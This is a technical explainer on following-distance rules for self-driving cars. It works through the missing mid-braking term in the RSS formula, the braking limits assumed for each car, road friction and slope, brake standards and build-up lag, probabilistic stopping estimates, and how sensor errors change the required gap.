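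The new term is the constant-speed formula with *a* replaced by *a* − *a_L*, the rate at which the closing speed falls while both cars brake.

At equal speeds the error is smaller. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, with the same brakes as before and a response time of 0.5 s, the original formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. The corrected gap is 1 m. The error still matters, even though nobody would choose to drive that close, because a proof shouldn't rest on a rule that permits contact.

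### How much the omission matters

The condition applies to the braking limits that the designer puts into the formula, and the cars' actual braking can differ from these without harm. Suppose the software computes its gap with a = 6 m/s² and a_L = 8 m/s². If the car then brakes at 9 m/s² behind a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s², the car is further back at every moment than the calculation assumed, and the lorry is further forward. The gap is therefore always longer than in the worst case, which was already safe. A designer who assumes weak braking for the software's own car and hard braking for every other vehicle avoids the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had this choice in mind, which may be why they gave the condition so little attention.

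A designer may use better information to shorten the gap. For example, they may assume stronger braking for the own car because its brakes and tyres are good that day, or weaker braking for the leader because it is a lorry. Both refinements are sensible, but either can make the own car's assumed braking harder than the leader's. *VLM-CASE* ties the own car's braking to the grip of the road but sets the leader's separately, and its distance formula has no term for a collision while the cars are still braking. On a dry road, the formula is therefore guaranteed to be right only if the leader's assumed braking is at least as hard as the own car's.

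A simple repair is never to enter a value for a_L lower than a. In the lorry example, this means assuming that the lorry can also brake at 8 m/s². The required gap becomes 56.25 − 25 = 31.25 m, which is safe but two and a half times what the following car needs. The exact repair avoids the excess distance but uses a formula with more cases.

### Getting the cases right

The supplement to the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues deals with those cases systematically. Ames, Xu and colleagues, in *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"*, ask two questions: which car is faster now, and which would stop first if both braked at their limits. Their controller adds a time gap of 1.8 s in every case and assumes no response delay. Leaving out the time gap, the table of cases looks like this in the symbols used here:

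| Faster now | Stops first | Gap lost while braking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, or equal | Own car, or together | none | 30 m/s at 8 m/s² behind 30 m/s at 4 m/s²: 0 m |
| Leader, or equal | Leader | (a_L v − a v_L)²/(2a a_L(a_L − a)) | 30 m/s at 6 m/s² behind 30 m/s at 8 m/s²: 18.75 m |
| Own car | Own car, or together | (v − v_L)²/2(a − a_L) | 30 m/s at 8 m/s² behind 20 m/s at 4 m/s²: 12.5 m |
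| Own car | Leader | v²/2a − v_L²/2a_L | 30 m/s at 6 m/s² behind 20 m/s at 8 m/s²: 50 m |

The third row is the mid-braking case that the RSS formula misses, and the fourth is the RSS formula without its response time. The second row is slightly too cautious when the leader is faster. If the self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from 32 m/s, the gap first grows by 1 m, because the leader is still faster, and then shrinks by 12 m. The car needs only 11 m, the difference between the two braking distances, but the entry is 12 m because it leaves out the initial growth.

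Ames and colleagues also derive an exact version, in which the car keeps its 1.8 s time gap throughout the stop, so the required distance shrinks as the car slows. This version has seventeen sub-cases, which helps explain why they offer the simpler table as well.

Koopman and colleagues did not consider which car stops first. Their correction applies whenever the follower brakes better and is faster at the end of the response time, but the moment of equal speeds in step 3 exists only if the leader is still moving by then. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which it is not. The leader drives at 18 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s, and the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a long response time of 2 s. Braking rates of 4 m/s² for the leader and 6 m/s² for the follower reproduce the paper's figures. When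 the follower starts to brake, it is doing 21 m/s and the leader 10 m/s. From that moment, the leader takes 2.5 s to stop and the follower 3.5 s. The correction places the smallest gap at 5.5 s, when both cars have already stopped. It gives 38.2 m, but the true requirement is 32.2 m, which the original RSS formula also gives.

With the third condition added, the mid-braking term applies if

- the own car's assumed braking is harder than the leader's,
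- the own car is faster than the leader when it starts to brake, and
- the own car would come to a standstill before the leader.

The original formula is right in all other cases. Koopman and colleagues' version is safe because it errs only towards longer gaps, but those gaps take up some of the road space that a more precise formula was meant to recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* includes all three conditions in its definition of the safe distance.

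Other recent work still omits the third condition. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing driving software and aims to keep only those in which a crash is physically avoidable. It calculates the distance below which braking cannot prevent a crash as the larger of the stopping-point formula and the mid-braking term, without checking whether the leader is still moving. If the own car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s², the stopping-point formula gives 49 m. This is correct, because the leader stops long before the own car. The mid-braking term gives 200 m, although the own car could stop for a stationary wall in 56 m. As printed, the formula therefore classes as unavoidable a crash that braking would prevent by a wide margin.

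### Models that keep the guarantee

Sidorenko and colleagues also generalise the rule in a more useful direction. RSS assumes that the own car may accelerate at a_acc for the whole response time. Real cruise controllers rarely do, and a designer who knows the controller can use that. Their method has three steps:

1. Find every combination of gap and speeds from which full braking only just avoids contact.
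2. Compute how the gap and speeds develop during the response time under the own car's actual controller.
3. Choose the starting gap so that the car arrives at one of the combinations from step 1 exactly when the response time ends.

If the controller is too complicated to compute, any simpler function that always gives at least as much acceleration can replace it in the calculation. The resulting gap is longer but still safe. In the running example, a car that might accelerate at 2 m/s² needs 39.1 m, and one that holds its speed needs 33.75 m. A car whose controller is certain to be slowing it at 2 m/s² throughout the response time needs only 28.6 m, but this shorter gap depends on that further assumption about the software.

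*Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) builds the guarantee into the car-following model. At every moment, the model computes where both cars would come to rest if the leader started braking now. With plenty of room, the car drives normally. With less, it brakes at v²/2B, where B is the distance still available for stopping, so it never brakes harder than the comfortable limit. Jin sets out exactly when comparing stopping points is enough, and finds the same exception as Sidorenko and colleagues, which is when the following car is already faster. The section containing the safety theorem assumes that the following car brakes at least as hard as the leader, but the proof assumes the reverse. Together, the two assumptions cover only equal braking rates. Under the proof's assumption alone, the model has the same restriction as RSS.

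Two cars that brake at the same rate cannot collide in mid-braking, and *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* uses a single comfortable rate for both. At equal speeds in the running example, the paper's gap is 15 m plus the minimum spacing. But the single rate is optimistic, because a leader whose driver sees a child on the road will brake harder than is comfortable. If the cars are 15 m apart and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the following car brakes at 6 m/s², they collide at a closing speed of 8.5 m/s.

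Platoons, in which several vehicles drive close together under automatic control, need the guarantee to hold for the whole row. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) first works out which combinations of gap and speeds are safe for one pair of vehicles under worst-case braking by the front one. In that analysis the relative speed never changes sign, so the gap only grows or only shrinks, and checking the gap at the end is enough to detect a collision at any point. The paper then derives conditions under which safety carries over from each pair to the next down the row.

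### What the rule assumes about the leader

With the mid-braking case repaired, the remaining weakness is what the proof assumes about the leader. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the proof fails if the leader brakes harder than a_L or drives backwards. Hasuo adds that it also fails if something else brings the leader to a sudden halt.

Suppose the leader in the running example brakes at 1 g, or 9.81 m/s², instead of the assumed 8. It stops in 46 m instead of 56, and the own car, following at 33.75 m, hits it at 11 m/s (40 km/h). The own car cannot rule this out because it cannot measure how hard the leader is able to brake. Koopman and colleagues list several things that could raise that limit, including better brakes or tyres fitted after purchase, low tyre pressure, changes to the bodywork and even the strength of the driver's leg. They note that most vehicles are not designed to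 brake above 1 g, but doubt that this holds for every vehicle on the road. Any finite a_L therefore assumes a limit on the other car's braking, and how high to set it depends on how much caution is acceptable.

The car in front may move backwards, either by rolling back after stopping on a hill or by reversing quickly into a parking space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, by common sense, the car in front may be to blame in both cases. For vehicles moving towards each other, RSS uses a separate formula that requires both to brake and adds their stopping distances. With the other values unchanged, a self-driving car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 13.3 m behind a standing car. If the car in front is reversing at 3 m/s and also responds within 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the required gap is 15.6 m. If it never brakes, no gap is enough unless the self-driving car reverses too.

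If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, it can stop within a metre or two, far faster than it could by braking. If it stops dead, a self-driving car following 33.75 m behind hits it at 26 m/s (94 km/h), having barely begun to slow down. Even if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² for one second before hitting the lorry, the self-driving car hits it at 19 m/s.

Hasuo excludes abrupt stops like this by assuming that no comet strikes the car ahead. He argues that nobody would blame the self-driving car for a crash caused by a comet, just as nobody would blame it for another driver's reckless cut-in. This is reasonable as an account of blame but weaker as an account of safety, because comets are a poor comparison for the common ways cars stop abruptly. Drivers run into the backs of traffic jams, and cars in pile-ups stop because they hit other vehicles. Engineers can foresee these events, and the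 self-driving car's occupants are hurt no matter who is liable.

### From constant speed to a standing obstacle

The rule can cover a crash ahead if a_L is high enough. As a_L grows, the leader's braking distance shrinks towards zero, and the required gap approaches the own car's full stopping distance. Jin describes the two ends of the scale: an infinite a_L represents a leader that stops instantly in an accident, and a_L = 0 a leader that keeps its speed. The three standard versions of the rule are therefore one rule with different values of a_L, but only if it includes the mid-braking term. The table shows an own car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, behind a leader at 20 m/s:

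| Assumed leader braking a_L | Original RSS formula | With the mid-braking term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keeps its speed) | 0 m | 13.3 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0 m | 20.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 23.3 m | 27.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m |
| 8 m/s² | 65 m | 65 m |
| no limit (stops dead) | 90 m | 90 m |

The first row of the right-hand column is the constant-speed rule with its response time. The original formula gives zero in that row because a leader that never stops has an infinite braking distance, and the formula subtracts all of it from the required gap. When the leader brakes at about 3.6 m/s² or harder, it would stop before the following car, and the two columns agree.

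In the last row, the leader's speed no longer matters. The 90 m is a time gap of three seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds behind a leader that drives at the same speed and brakes at 8 m/s². Even that distance is enough only if the following car actually brakes at 6 m/s².

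## How hard the car can brake

A braking-leader rule needs two figures for maximum braking, and a cautious designer sets the first low and the second high. The guaranteed braking a is a lower limit for the self-driving car, so it has to hold even with worn tyres on a damp road. The assumed leader braking a_L is an upper limit for the car ahead, so it has to cover how hard that car could brake with good tyres on a dry road.

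An average braking rate is the wrong input for either car. If a designer enters a typical emergency figure of 7 m/s² for both, the required gap at 30 m/s is only 15 m. If the following car really manages 6 m/s² and the leader 8 m/s², each entry is off by only 1 m/s², but the required gap is 33.75 m.

The next table starts from the running example, with both cars at 30 m/s, and changes one braking figure at a time:

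| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None (a = 6 m/s², a_L = 8 m/s²) | 33.75 m |
| Own car brakes at 5 m/s² | 48.75 m |
| Own car brakes at 3 m/s² | 108.75 m |
| Leader brakes at 9 m/s² | 40 m |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Leader stops dead | 90 m |

Misjudging how hard the self-driving car can brake can add far more to the required gap than misjudging the leader's braking. The rule assumes the leader travels 56.25 m while braking, so the required gap grows by at most that much, even if the leader stops instantly. Weak brakes or a slippery road can increase the self-driving car's own stopping distance by any amount.

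### Grip and slope

When the brakes slow the wheels, friction between the tyres and the road slows the car. The largest friction force a tyre can produce is the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the tyre onto the road. Very roughly, μ is 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.5 on a wet road and 0.1 on ice.

On a road that descends at an angle θ, the hardest possible braking follows in four steps:

1. A car of mass m presses on the road with a force mg cos θ.
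2. The tyres can therefore hold it back with at most μmg cos θ.
3. Gravity pulls the car downhill with mg sin θ, against the brakes.
4. The difference between the two forces, divided by m, is the deceleration.

a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

The mass cancels, as it did in the energy balance for the braking distance. On an uphill road the sine changes sign, and the slope helps. These are the results for a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h):

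| Road | Hardest braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.8, level | 7.8 m/s² | 40 m |
| μ = 0.8, 6% descent | 7.2 m/s² | 43 m |
| μ = 0.5, level | 4.9 m/s² | 64 m |
| μ = 0.1, level | 0.98 m/s² | 320 m |
| μ = 0.1, 6% descent | 0.39 m/s² | 800 m |

The same slope adds 3 m to the braking distance on dry asphalt and nearly half a kilometre on ice. In both cases gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.6 m/s², which is a small part of the 7.8 m/s² available on level asphalt but more than half of the 0.98 m/s² available on level ice. On a 10% descent with μ = 0.1, gravity cancels the braking force and the car slides on at the same speed.

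Braking at 6 m/s², as in the running example, requires a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.61 on a level road. Premise 2 of the safety argument is therefore false on a wet road with μ = 0.5, even if nothing is wrong with the car. Friction also does not firmly limit how hard the leading car can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that μ can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot cap it without restricting which tyres people may fit.

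A designer can also be misled by applying the same μ to both cars. If μ is 0.5 for both, neither can brake harder than 4.9 m/s², their braking distances cancel, and the required gap at 30 m/s falls to 15 m. The formula then allows a shorter gap on a wet road than on a dry one, where the gap is 33.75 m. This is correct if both cars have exactly the same grip, but the gap is too short if the own car has even slightly less. With μ = 0.5 under the leader and 0.4 under the own car, the required gap is 38 m, and with 0.3 under the own car it is 76 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen in snow, when the leader brakes on a cleared wheel track and the car behind runs slightly to one side of it, on ice.

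### Grip in a curve

Steering and braking draw on the same grip. To follow a curve of radius R, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. The sideways force and the braking force act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and their total cannot exceed the grip. On a level road this leaves, for braking,

a = √((μg)² − (v²/R)²)

At 30 m/s, a curve with a radius of 300 m uses 3 m/s² of the tyres' grip. If μ is 0.8, the tyres can still brake at 7.3 m/s², only slightly less than the 7.8 m/s² possible on a straight road. If μ is 0.5, braking falls from 4.9 to 3.9 m/s², but the curve uses less grip as the car slows, so the stopping distance increases only from 92 m to 99 m. If μ is 0.3, the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s² in total, and the car runs wide even without braking.

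Banking complicates this further, because it can increase or reduce the force pressing the car onto the road, depending on which way the road tilts.

### Load, tyres and hot brakes

Mass cancels from the formula only when grip limits braking. When the brakes are the limit, the maximum braking force is fixed, so a heavier vehicle decelerates more slowly. For example, brakes that produce at most 9,000 N can slow a 1,500 kg car at 6 m/s². With 300 kg of passengers and luggage, the same brakes can slow it at only 5 m/s², and the braking distance from 30 m/s grows from 75 m to 90 m.

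Koopman and colleagues list other things that can make the self-driving car brake less hard than expected. Worn brake linings, shallow tread, a damaged actuator and over-inflated tyres last for weeks, and a workshop can find them. Anti-lock braking and stability control can interact with the brakes in unexpected ways. Cold tyres, water splashed onto the brakes and brake fade (the loss of force in overheated brakes) come and go within minutes, so a morning inspection is little help in predicting them.

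Some of these causes occur together. A long descent heats the brakes, and the slope itself reduces deceleration. If fade takes away a fifth of the own car's braking force on a 6% descent, its deceleration drops from 6 m/s² to 4.2 m/s², and the braking distance from 30 m/s is 107 m. A designer who treats fade and slope as independent would underestimate how often they coincide.

### What brake tests guarantee

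The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sets the distances within which new vehicles must stop in brake tests. These distances give the designer a legal minimum for braking performance.

*Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), specifies favourable test conditions for passenger cars. The air temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, the slope is at most 1%, the tyres are at the recommended pressure, and the brakes are in factory condition at the start of the test programme. The surface has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, measured with a standard reference tyre. A car that used all of that grip would brake at 10 m/s², twice what a wet road with μ = 0.5 allows. The result is therefore evidence about the car's brakes, not about the roads it will later drive on.

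For heavy trucks, NHTSA shortened the permitted distances in a rule published as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009). It applies to tractors, the vehicles that pull semi-trailers, and the test speed is 60 mph (26.8 m/s):

| Tractor | Permitted distance | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded, before the 2009 rule | 355 ft (108 m) | 3.3 m/s² |
| Loaded, most tractors | 250 ft (76 m) | 4.7 m/s² |
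| Loaded, the heaviest tractors | 310 ft (94 m) | 3.8 m/s² |
| Unloaded | 235 ft (72 m) | 5.0 m/s² |
| With one failure in the brake system | 720 ft (219 m) | 1.6 m/s² |

NHTSA concluded from tests at its research centre and data from an outside firm that typical three-axle tractors could meet the shorter distances with better drum or disc brakes. It also noted that some trucks on the road already met them, which means those trucks could brake at 4.7 m/s² or more when the law required 3.3 m/s².

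A self-driving truck that brakes at 4.7 m/s² and follows a car at 30 m/s needs a gap of 54 m, compared with 33.75 m for the example car. To also cover a failure in the brake system that reduces braking to 1.6 m/s², the truck would need a gap of more than 230 m.

When the truck is the leader, the legal figure is the wrong value for a_L, because it is a minimum and a_L has to be a maximum. Neither of the two American standards sets an upper limit on how hard a vehicle may stop. A designer who enters a_L = 4.7 m/s² for a truck gets a required gap of only about 3 m at 30 m/s, even with the mid-braking correction. If the truck brakes at 6 m/s², the following car needs 15 m. The test also uses a trailer without brakes, to isolate the tractor, so the result does not describe a complete truck with brakes on every wheel.

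### Force takes time to build up

The response time ρ ends when the own car starts to brake, but full braking comes later. Suppose the deceleration rises in a straight line from zero to a over a build-up time t_b. During the build-up the car brakes at a/2 on average, so it loses as much speed as it would have lost with full braking for half the time. The effect is nearly the same as if full braking had begun t_b/2 late, and it adds a distance of about

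v × t_b/2

At 30 m/s with t_b = 0.4 s, the brake build-up adds 6 m, which increases the example car's stopping distance from 90 m to 96 m. (The exact formula subtracts a × t_b²/24, which is 4 cm here.) If the rule ignores the build-up, the car hits a stationary obstacle at 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

Designers can easily correct this by adding half the build-up time to ρ, which gives 0.7 s in the example. The American test for cars measures stopping distance from the moment force is applied to the brake control, so the measured distance already includes the build-up.

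The lead car's brakes also take time to reach full force, which gives the following car a few extra metres that the formula leaves out. A designer could include those metres, but only by making another assumption about someone else's car.

Control engineers often use a slightly different model, a *first-order lag*. The braking force rises at a rate proportional to the remaining gap to its target, so it increases quickly at first and then more slowly. It reaches 63% of the target after one time constant, τ. The lag adds about v × τ to the stopping distance.

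Chen, Molnar and Orosz, in *Feasible Safe Connected Cruise Control with Backstepping Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how such a lag affects a cruise controller with limited braking. Their car can command at most 8 m/s² of braking and has a top speed of 25 m/s. The safety condition allows for the car ahead stopping instantly and adds a 1 m margin. Without a lag, the car needs a gap of 1 + v²/(2 × 8) metres, which is about 40 m at 25 m/s.

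With a lag of 0.6 s, the designers base the condition on braking at 6 m/s² and keep the other 2 m/s² in reserve. The software can then command harder braking than it needs, so that the slow brakes approach 6 m/s² sooner. The required reserve grows with the lag and the top speed. The condition also includes a term that depends on how hard the car is already braking. At 25 m/s, the car needs 53 m to stop if it is already braking at 6 m/s² and 76 m if it is cruising, because its braking still has to build up from zero.

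Chen and colleagues prove that their controller never commands more braking than the car can deliver. In a simulated emergency, the leader braked to a halt at 10 m/s², and the car with the lag stopped safely behind it. A car with the same lag that commanded its full 8 m/s² at once would need about 54 m to stop from a steady 25 m/s, including the 1 m margin. The controller needs 22 m more because it uses a condition simple enough to enforce continuously, and a faster braking system would not eliminate all of that extra distance.

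### From 1.4 metres to 727

The gaps above assume that the designer knows both braking figures. Koopman and colleagues calculated what happens when the designer knows only a range for each. Both cars drive at 25 m/s, and the own car may accelerate at 0.3 g during a response time of 0.5 s. They divided the own car's braking into seven ranges and the leader's into six. For every pair, they computed the gap that is safe if the own car brakes at the weak end of its range and the leader at the strong end of its own. Part of their table, in metres:

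| Leader's braking | Own car 0.05–0.1 g | Own car 0.3–0.4 g | Own car 0.6–1.0 g | Own car 1 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 | 26 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674 | 79 | 19 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 100 | 41 | 17 |
| 1 g or more | 727 | 132 | 72 | 49 |

The longest gap, 727 m, is a time gap of 29 seconds. It applies when the following car brakes at 0.05 g, as on very slippery ice, and the leader stops instantly. The calculation includes an instant stop because the "1 g or more" category has no upper limit. This also makes every gap in the bottom row about 32 m longer than the one above it, because a leader braking at 1 g from 25 m/s travels that far before stopping.

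The gap in the table depends much more on the own car's braking than on the leader's. Behind a leader that brakes at up to 1 g, the gap shrinks from 695 m to 17 m as the own car's braking improves. Braking distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, so the gap changes fastest when the road is slippery. A car that can brake at only 0.05 g instead of 0.1 g needs 357 m more, whereas the same error of 0.05 g between 0.95 g and 1 g adds 2 m. A car therefore needs to know its grip most precisely on slippery roads.

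The width of the ranges also matters. In the top left corner, both cars might be on the same ice, but the gap is still 621 m because the leader's range extends to 0.3 g. If the designer could be sure that the leader could brake at no more than 0.1 g, the gap would be 409 m.

### Putting a probability on the stop

Instead of a guarantee, a designer can ask how likely the car is to need more than a given distance. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, answer this by simulating the same emergency stop many times with slightly different conditions. (AEB stands for automatic emergency braking.) The obstacle stands still, and the controller commands 6 m/s² through a lag of 0.15 s. Each run draws five quantities at random from bell-shaped distributions:

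- the speed, 30 m/s on average with a standard deviation of 2 m/s;
- the friction coefficient, 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1;
- the slope, level on average with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, or about 5%;
- the mass and the air drag of the car.

In 12,000 runs the car needed 79.2 m to stop on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2 m. The shortest stop took 44 m and the longest 134 m. The average is close to the hand calculation, which gives 75 m for braking and 4.4 m for the lag.

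| Distance at which braking starts | Share of runs that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| 79.2 m (the average) | about 47% |
| 100.6 m | 5% |
| 111.1 m | 1% |
| 122.7 m | 0.1% |

In Karjol and Alawneh's analysis, a car that starts to brake at its average stopping distance hits the obstacle almost half the time, and starting 32 m earlier reduces the risk to 1%. This is a useful warning against putting averages into a stopping-distance formula. The 32 m figure is less useful because it depends mostly on how much they let the speed vary.

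A difference of 2 m/s in speed changes the stopping distance by about 10 m, while one standard deviation of slope changes it by about 6 m. Friction rarely matters, since it limits a 6 m/s² stop only when μ is below 0.61, in about 3% of the runs. But a self-driving car knows its own speed to much better than 2 m/s, and it can compute its threshold for its current speed. With the speed fixed at 30 m/s and everything else unchanged, the margin for a 1% risk is roughly 17 m. A map that includes gradients would reduce the margin further.

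The same distributions make the result too optimistic about slippery roads. Ice with μ = 0.1 lies seven standard deviations below the average, so the simulation almost never produces it. Stopping from 30 m/s on such ice takes at least 459 m. If just 2% of real emergency stops happened on it, any shorter distance would leave the risk above 1%. The model also leaves out brake fade, curves, and the time before the controller commands the brakes. At 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s would add 15 m.

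Karjol and Alawneh want cars to run such simulations while driving. A computer built for vehicles can finish about 25,000 runs in 530 ms, within the time limit they base on human reaction time. At 30 m/s, the car travels 16 m in 530 ms, about half the simulation's recommended margin. Calculating the distances in advance and storing them would avoid the delay.

### Planning for the worst road

The simplest way to handle this uncertainty is to use the worst-case braking value. With a = 0.05 g, the own car's braking distance from 30 m/s is 917 m. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day. They also argue that if the "worst" value is only probably the worst, choosing it "simply buries the problem".

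One example is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The lead car slides down one side and up the other. The self-driving car, far behind, starts down on dry road, hits the ice halfway and cannot stop. Meanwhile the lead car slides backwards off the far slope, and the two collide at the bottom despite the long gap the self-driving car had left.

Slowing down is a better response to ice than increasing the gap, provided the car has information about the ice beforehand. If μ is 0.1, the example car can stop within its usual 90 m, response time included, from 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). This is less than half its usual speed, but the car does not need a kilometre of empty road.

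Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the conditions in which a car may operate, its *operational design domain*, into many small regions. One region might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might be any hill with patches of ice. Within each region, the designer fixes limits for a and a_L, proves the braking-leader rule for the worst case inside those limits, and tests that worst case on a real track. The car's software determines which region the car is in and keeps the corresponding gap. As conditions change, the car moves from cell to cell in their table.

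The designer can put most effort into common conditions and cover rare ones crudely. A company might begin with a car that drives below 20 km/h almost everywhere, then add regions that allow higher speeds as it proves and tests them. A region can also represent a fault in the car, such as weakened brakes. For conditions outside every region, the car needs a fallback, which is usually to stop.

The weak point is the boundary between regions. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s on a dry road and keeps the 41 m gap from the table behind its leader. If the road under it turns icy and it can now rely on braking at only 0.1 g, the required gap rises to 338 m. The induction that supports RSS starts from a safe gap, but here the gap becomes unsafe without any action by a driver or software. If the leader reaches dry road and brakes hard at that moment, the following car cannot avoid a crash by braking.

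So the car has to change regions before road conditions change. Koopman and colleagues would have it slow down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather, because bridges freeze before the rest of the road. They would also have it allow for ice patches after recent rain or snow in freezing temperatures, even if it has detected none. This works for hazards that can be predicted from a map and a thermometer, but not for a sudden spill, such as the load of slime eels they give as an example.

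The scheme separates two questions that a single worst-case value combines. If the car has identified its region correctly, the gap can be proved safe, but whether it has done so remains a matter of probability. The paper leaves the mathematics of switching to future work.

### Knowing the grip before braking

A separate region for ice is useful only if the car can tell that it is on ice. This is hard to detect by braking, because friction sets an upper limit on the braking force, and braking below that limit shows only that the limit is higher than the force used. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² without sliding, then μ is at least 0.1. Dry asphalt meets that bound and ice very nearly does, so gentle braking does little to distinguish them.

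The car can confirm that it can brake at 6 m/s² only by doing so, with traffic behind it. A milder test leads to a longer gap. If the car assumes only the 2 m/s² it has tested, its braking distance from 30 m/s is 225 m, three times the figure in the running example. Each test also measures braking only on road the car has already covered. A half-second test at full braking covers 14 m, while the emergency stop would need the next 75 m.

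Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car should occasionally apply its brakes to check that they still work as expected, though they add that engineers have yet to find out how much testing is worthwhile. Such tests are more useful for checking the brakes than the road, because the car soon leaves the stretch of road it tested.

Other evidence is indirect. Outside temperature, rain, weather reports and messages from other vehicles all help a car estimate how likely the road is to be slippery. But a weather service describes a whole area, while a stop depends on the few strips of road under the tyres. Koopman and colleagues also point out that such a service becomes safety-critical as soon as a car relies on it to set its following distance. If the car ahead slows at 8 m/s² on a level road, μ must be at least 0.82 for its tyres at that spot. This may not hold for the self-driving car, which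 may have different tyres and run over a different strip of road.

Indirect evidence, such as a forecast, can justify caution when it suggests that the road is slippery. It is a much weaker reason to shorten the gap, because the rule needs a minimum value for grip and a forecast gives only a likelihood. Designs such as *VLM-CASE*, which adjust the gap to the road's reported grip, are only as reliable as that report.

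### Brake tests for cars without pedals

The US brake standard for cars requires a foot control for the main brakes and measures stopping distance from the moment someone applies force to that control. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to change this for vehicles that only software can drive, but it states in its summary of the proposal that the stopping-distance requirements "would still apply to all subject vehicles".

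According to NHTSA's announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, manufacturers could leave out hand and foot controls in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. These vehicles would have to meet the same stopping distances through alternative test procedures. Self-driving cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing requirements.

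The most relevant proposed change is to the definition of stopping distance, which the law firm Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. For a car without a pedal, the distance would run from the moment the driving software transmits its electronic brake command, which NHTSA regards as equivalent to the moment a foot presses the pedal. The permitted distance would then include the distance travelled during any delay between the command and the brakes, and while the braking force builds up. That is close to what a designer needs for a stopping-distance rule, since the software has the exact time of its own command. The commands would also have to come from systems on board, so a manufacturer could not rely on a remote operator to apply the brakes.

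The test would still take place on a grippy, nearly level surface above freezing, so it could confirm a value of *a* only for a new car in good conditions. The designer would have to find the value for a wet road or a worn car some other way.

NHTSA (2026) extended the period for comments on the proposal from July 27 to August 26.

According to NHTSA, the update ensures that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", and the agency is developing separate requirements for how they perform in real traffic. The proposed test would begin with the command to stop, so it could not show whether a car notices an obstacle too late.

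## What the car sees and how soon it reacts

A stopping-distance formula takes the gap, both speeds and the response time ρ as known. On the road, the car must measure the gap and the speeds with imperfect sensors, and ρ depends on how soon its software recognises what the sensors have picked up.

### How measurement errors carry through

A gap reading that is 1 m too long leaves the car 1 m short. Errors in speed cost more, because the formula squares the speeds. If the reading of the own car's speed is off by a small amount e, the braking distance v²/2a changes by about e × v/a, and the response distance by e × ρ. The leader's term changes by e × v_L/a_L. With both cars at 30 m/s, the running example gives:

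| Error | Change in the required gap |
|---|---|
| 1 m in the gap | 1 m |
| 1 m/s in the own car's speed | 5.5 m (5 m braking, 0.5 m response) |
| 1 m/s in the leader's speed | 3.75 m |
| 0.1 s in the response time | 3 m |

Measurement errors are dangerous when the car overestimates the gap or the leader's speed, or underestimates its own speed. If the software measures the leader's speed as 31 m/s when it is 30 m/s, it accepts a gap of 30 m instead of 33.75 m. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits it at nearly 7 m/s (24 km/h).

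Some measurement errors partly cancel. Radar measures the closing speed directly, and the self-driving car's software subtracts it from the car's own speed to get the speed of the car ahead. If the speedometer reads 1 m/s low, both speeds come out 1 m/s low, and the required gap comes out only about 1.75 m too short.

A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, usually has to work out an object's speed by comparing its positions in different scans. Suppose each position is accurate to 0.1 m and the scans are 0.1 s apart. The two errors can add up to 0.2 m, so the speed can be wrong by 2 m/s, which changes the required gap by 7.5 m. Comparing positions half a second apart cuts the speed error to 0.4 m/s. But the result is then an average over that half second, so if the car ahead is braking at 8 m/s², the estimate is again 2 m/s too high. Tracking software does better by combining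 many scans, but it must recognise the same object in each one.

A designer who knows the maximum measurement errors can use the worst-case values in the rule. If the gap is 0.5 m shorter than measured, the car 0.2 m/s faster and the vehicle ahead 1 m/s slower, the required gap rises from 33.75 m to about 39 m. This does not cover outright mistakes. If the software takes a stationary lorry for a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, it calculates a required gap of 33.75 m when the car needs 90 m.

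### What the response time contains

The response time is the sum of several delays. As an illustration, a sensor that scans ten times a second may take 0.1 s to register the event, two more scans to confirm it take 0.2 s, a controller running at 20 Hz takes 0.05 s to decide to brake, and the command takes 0.1 s to reach the brakes. The total is 0.45 s, close to the 0.5 s in the running example, not counting the time the brakes take to build up force.

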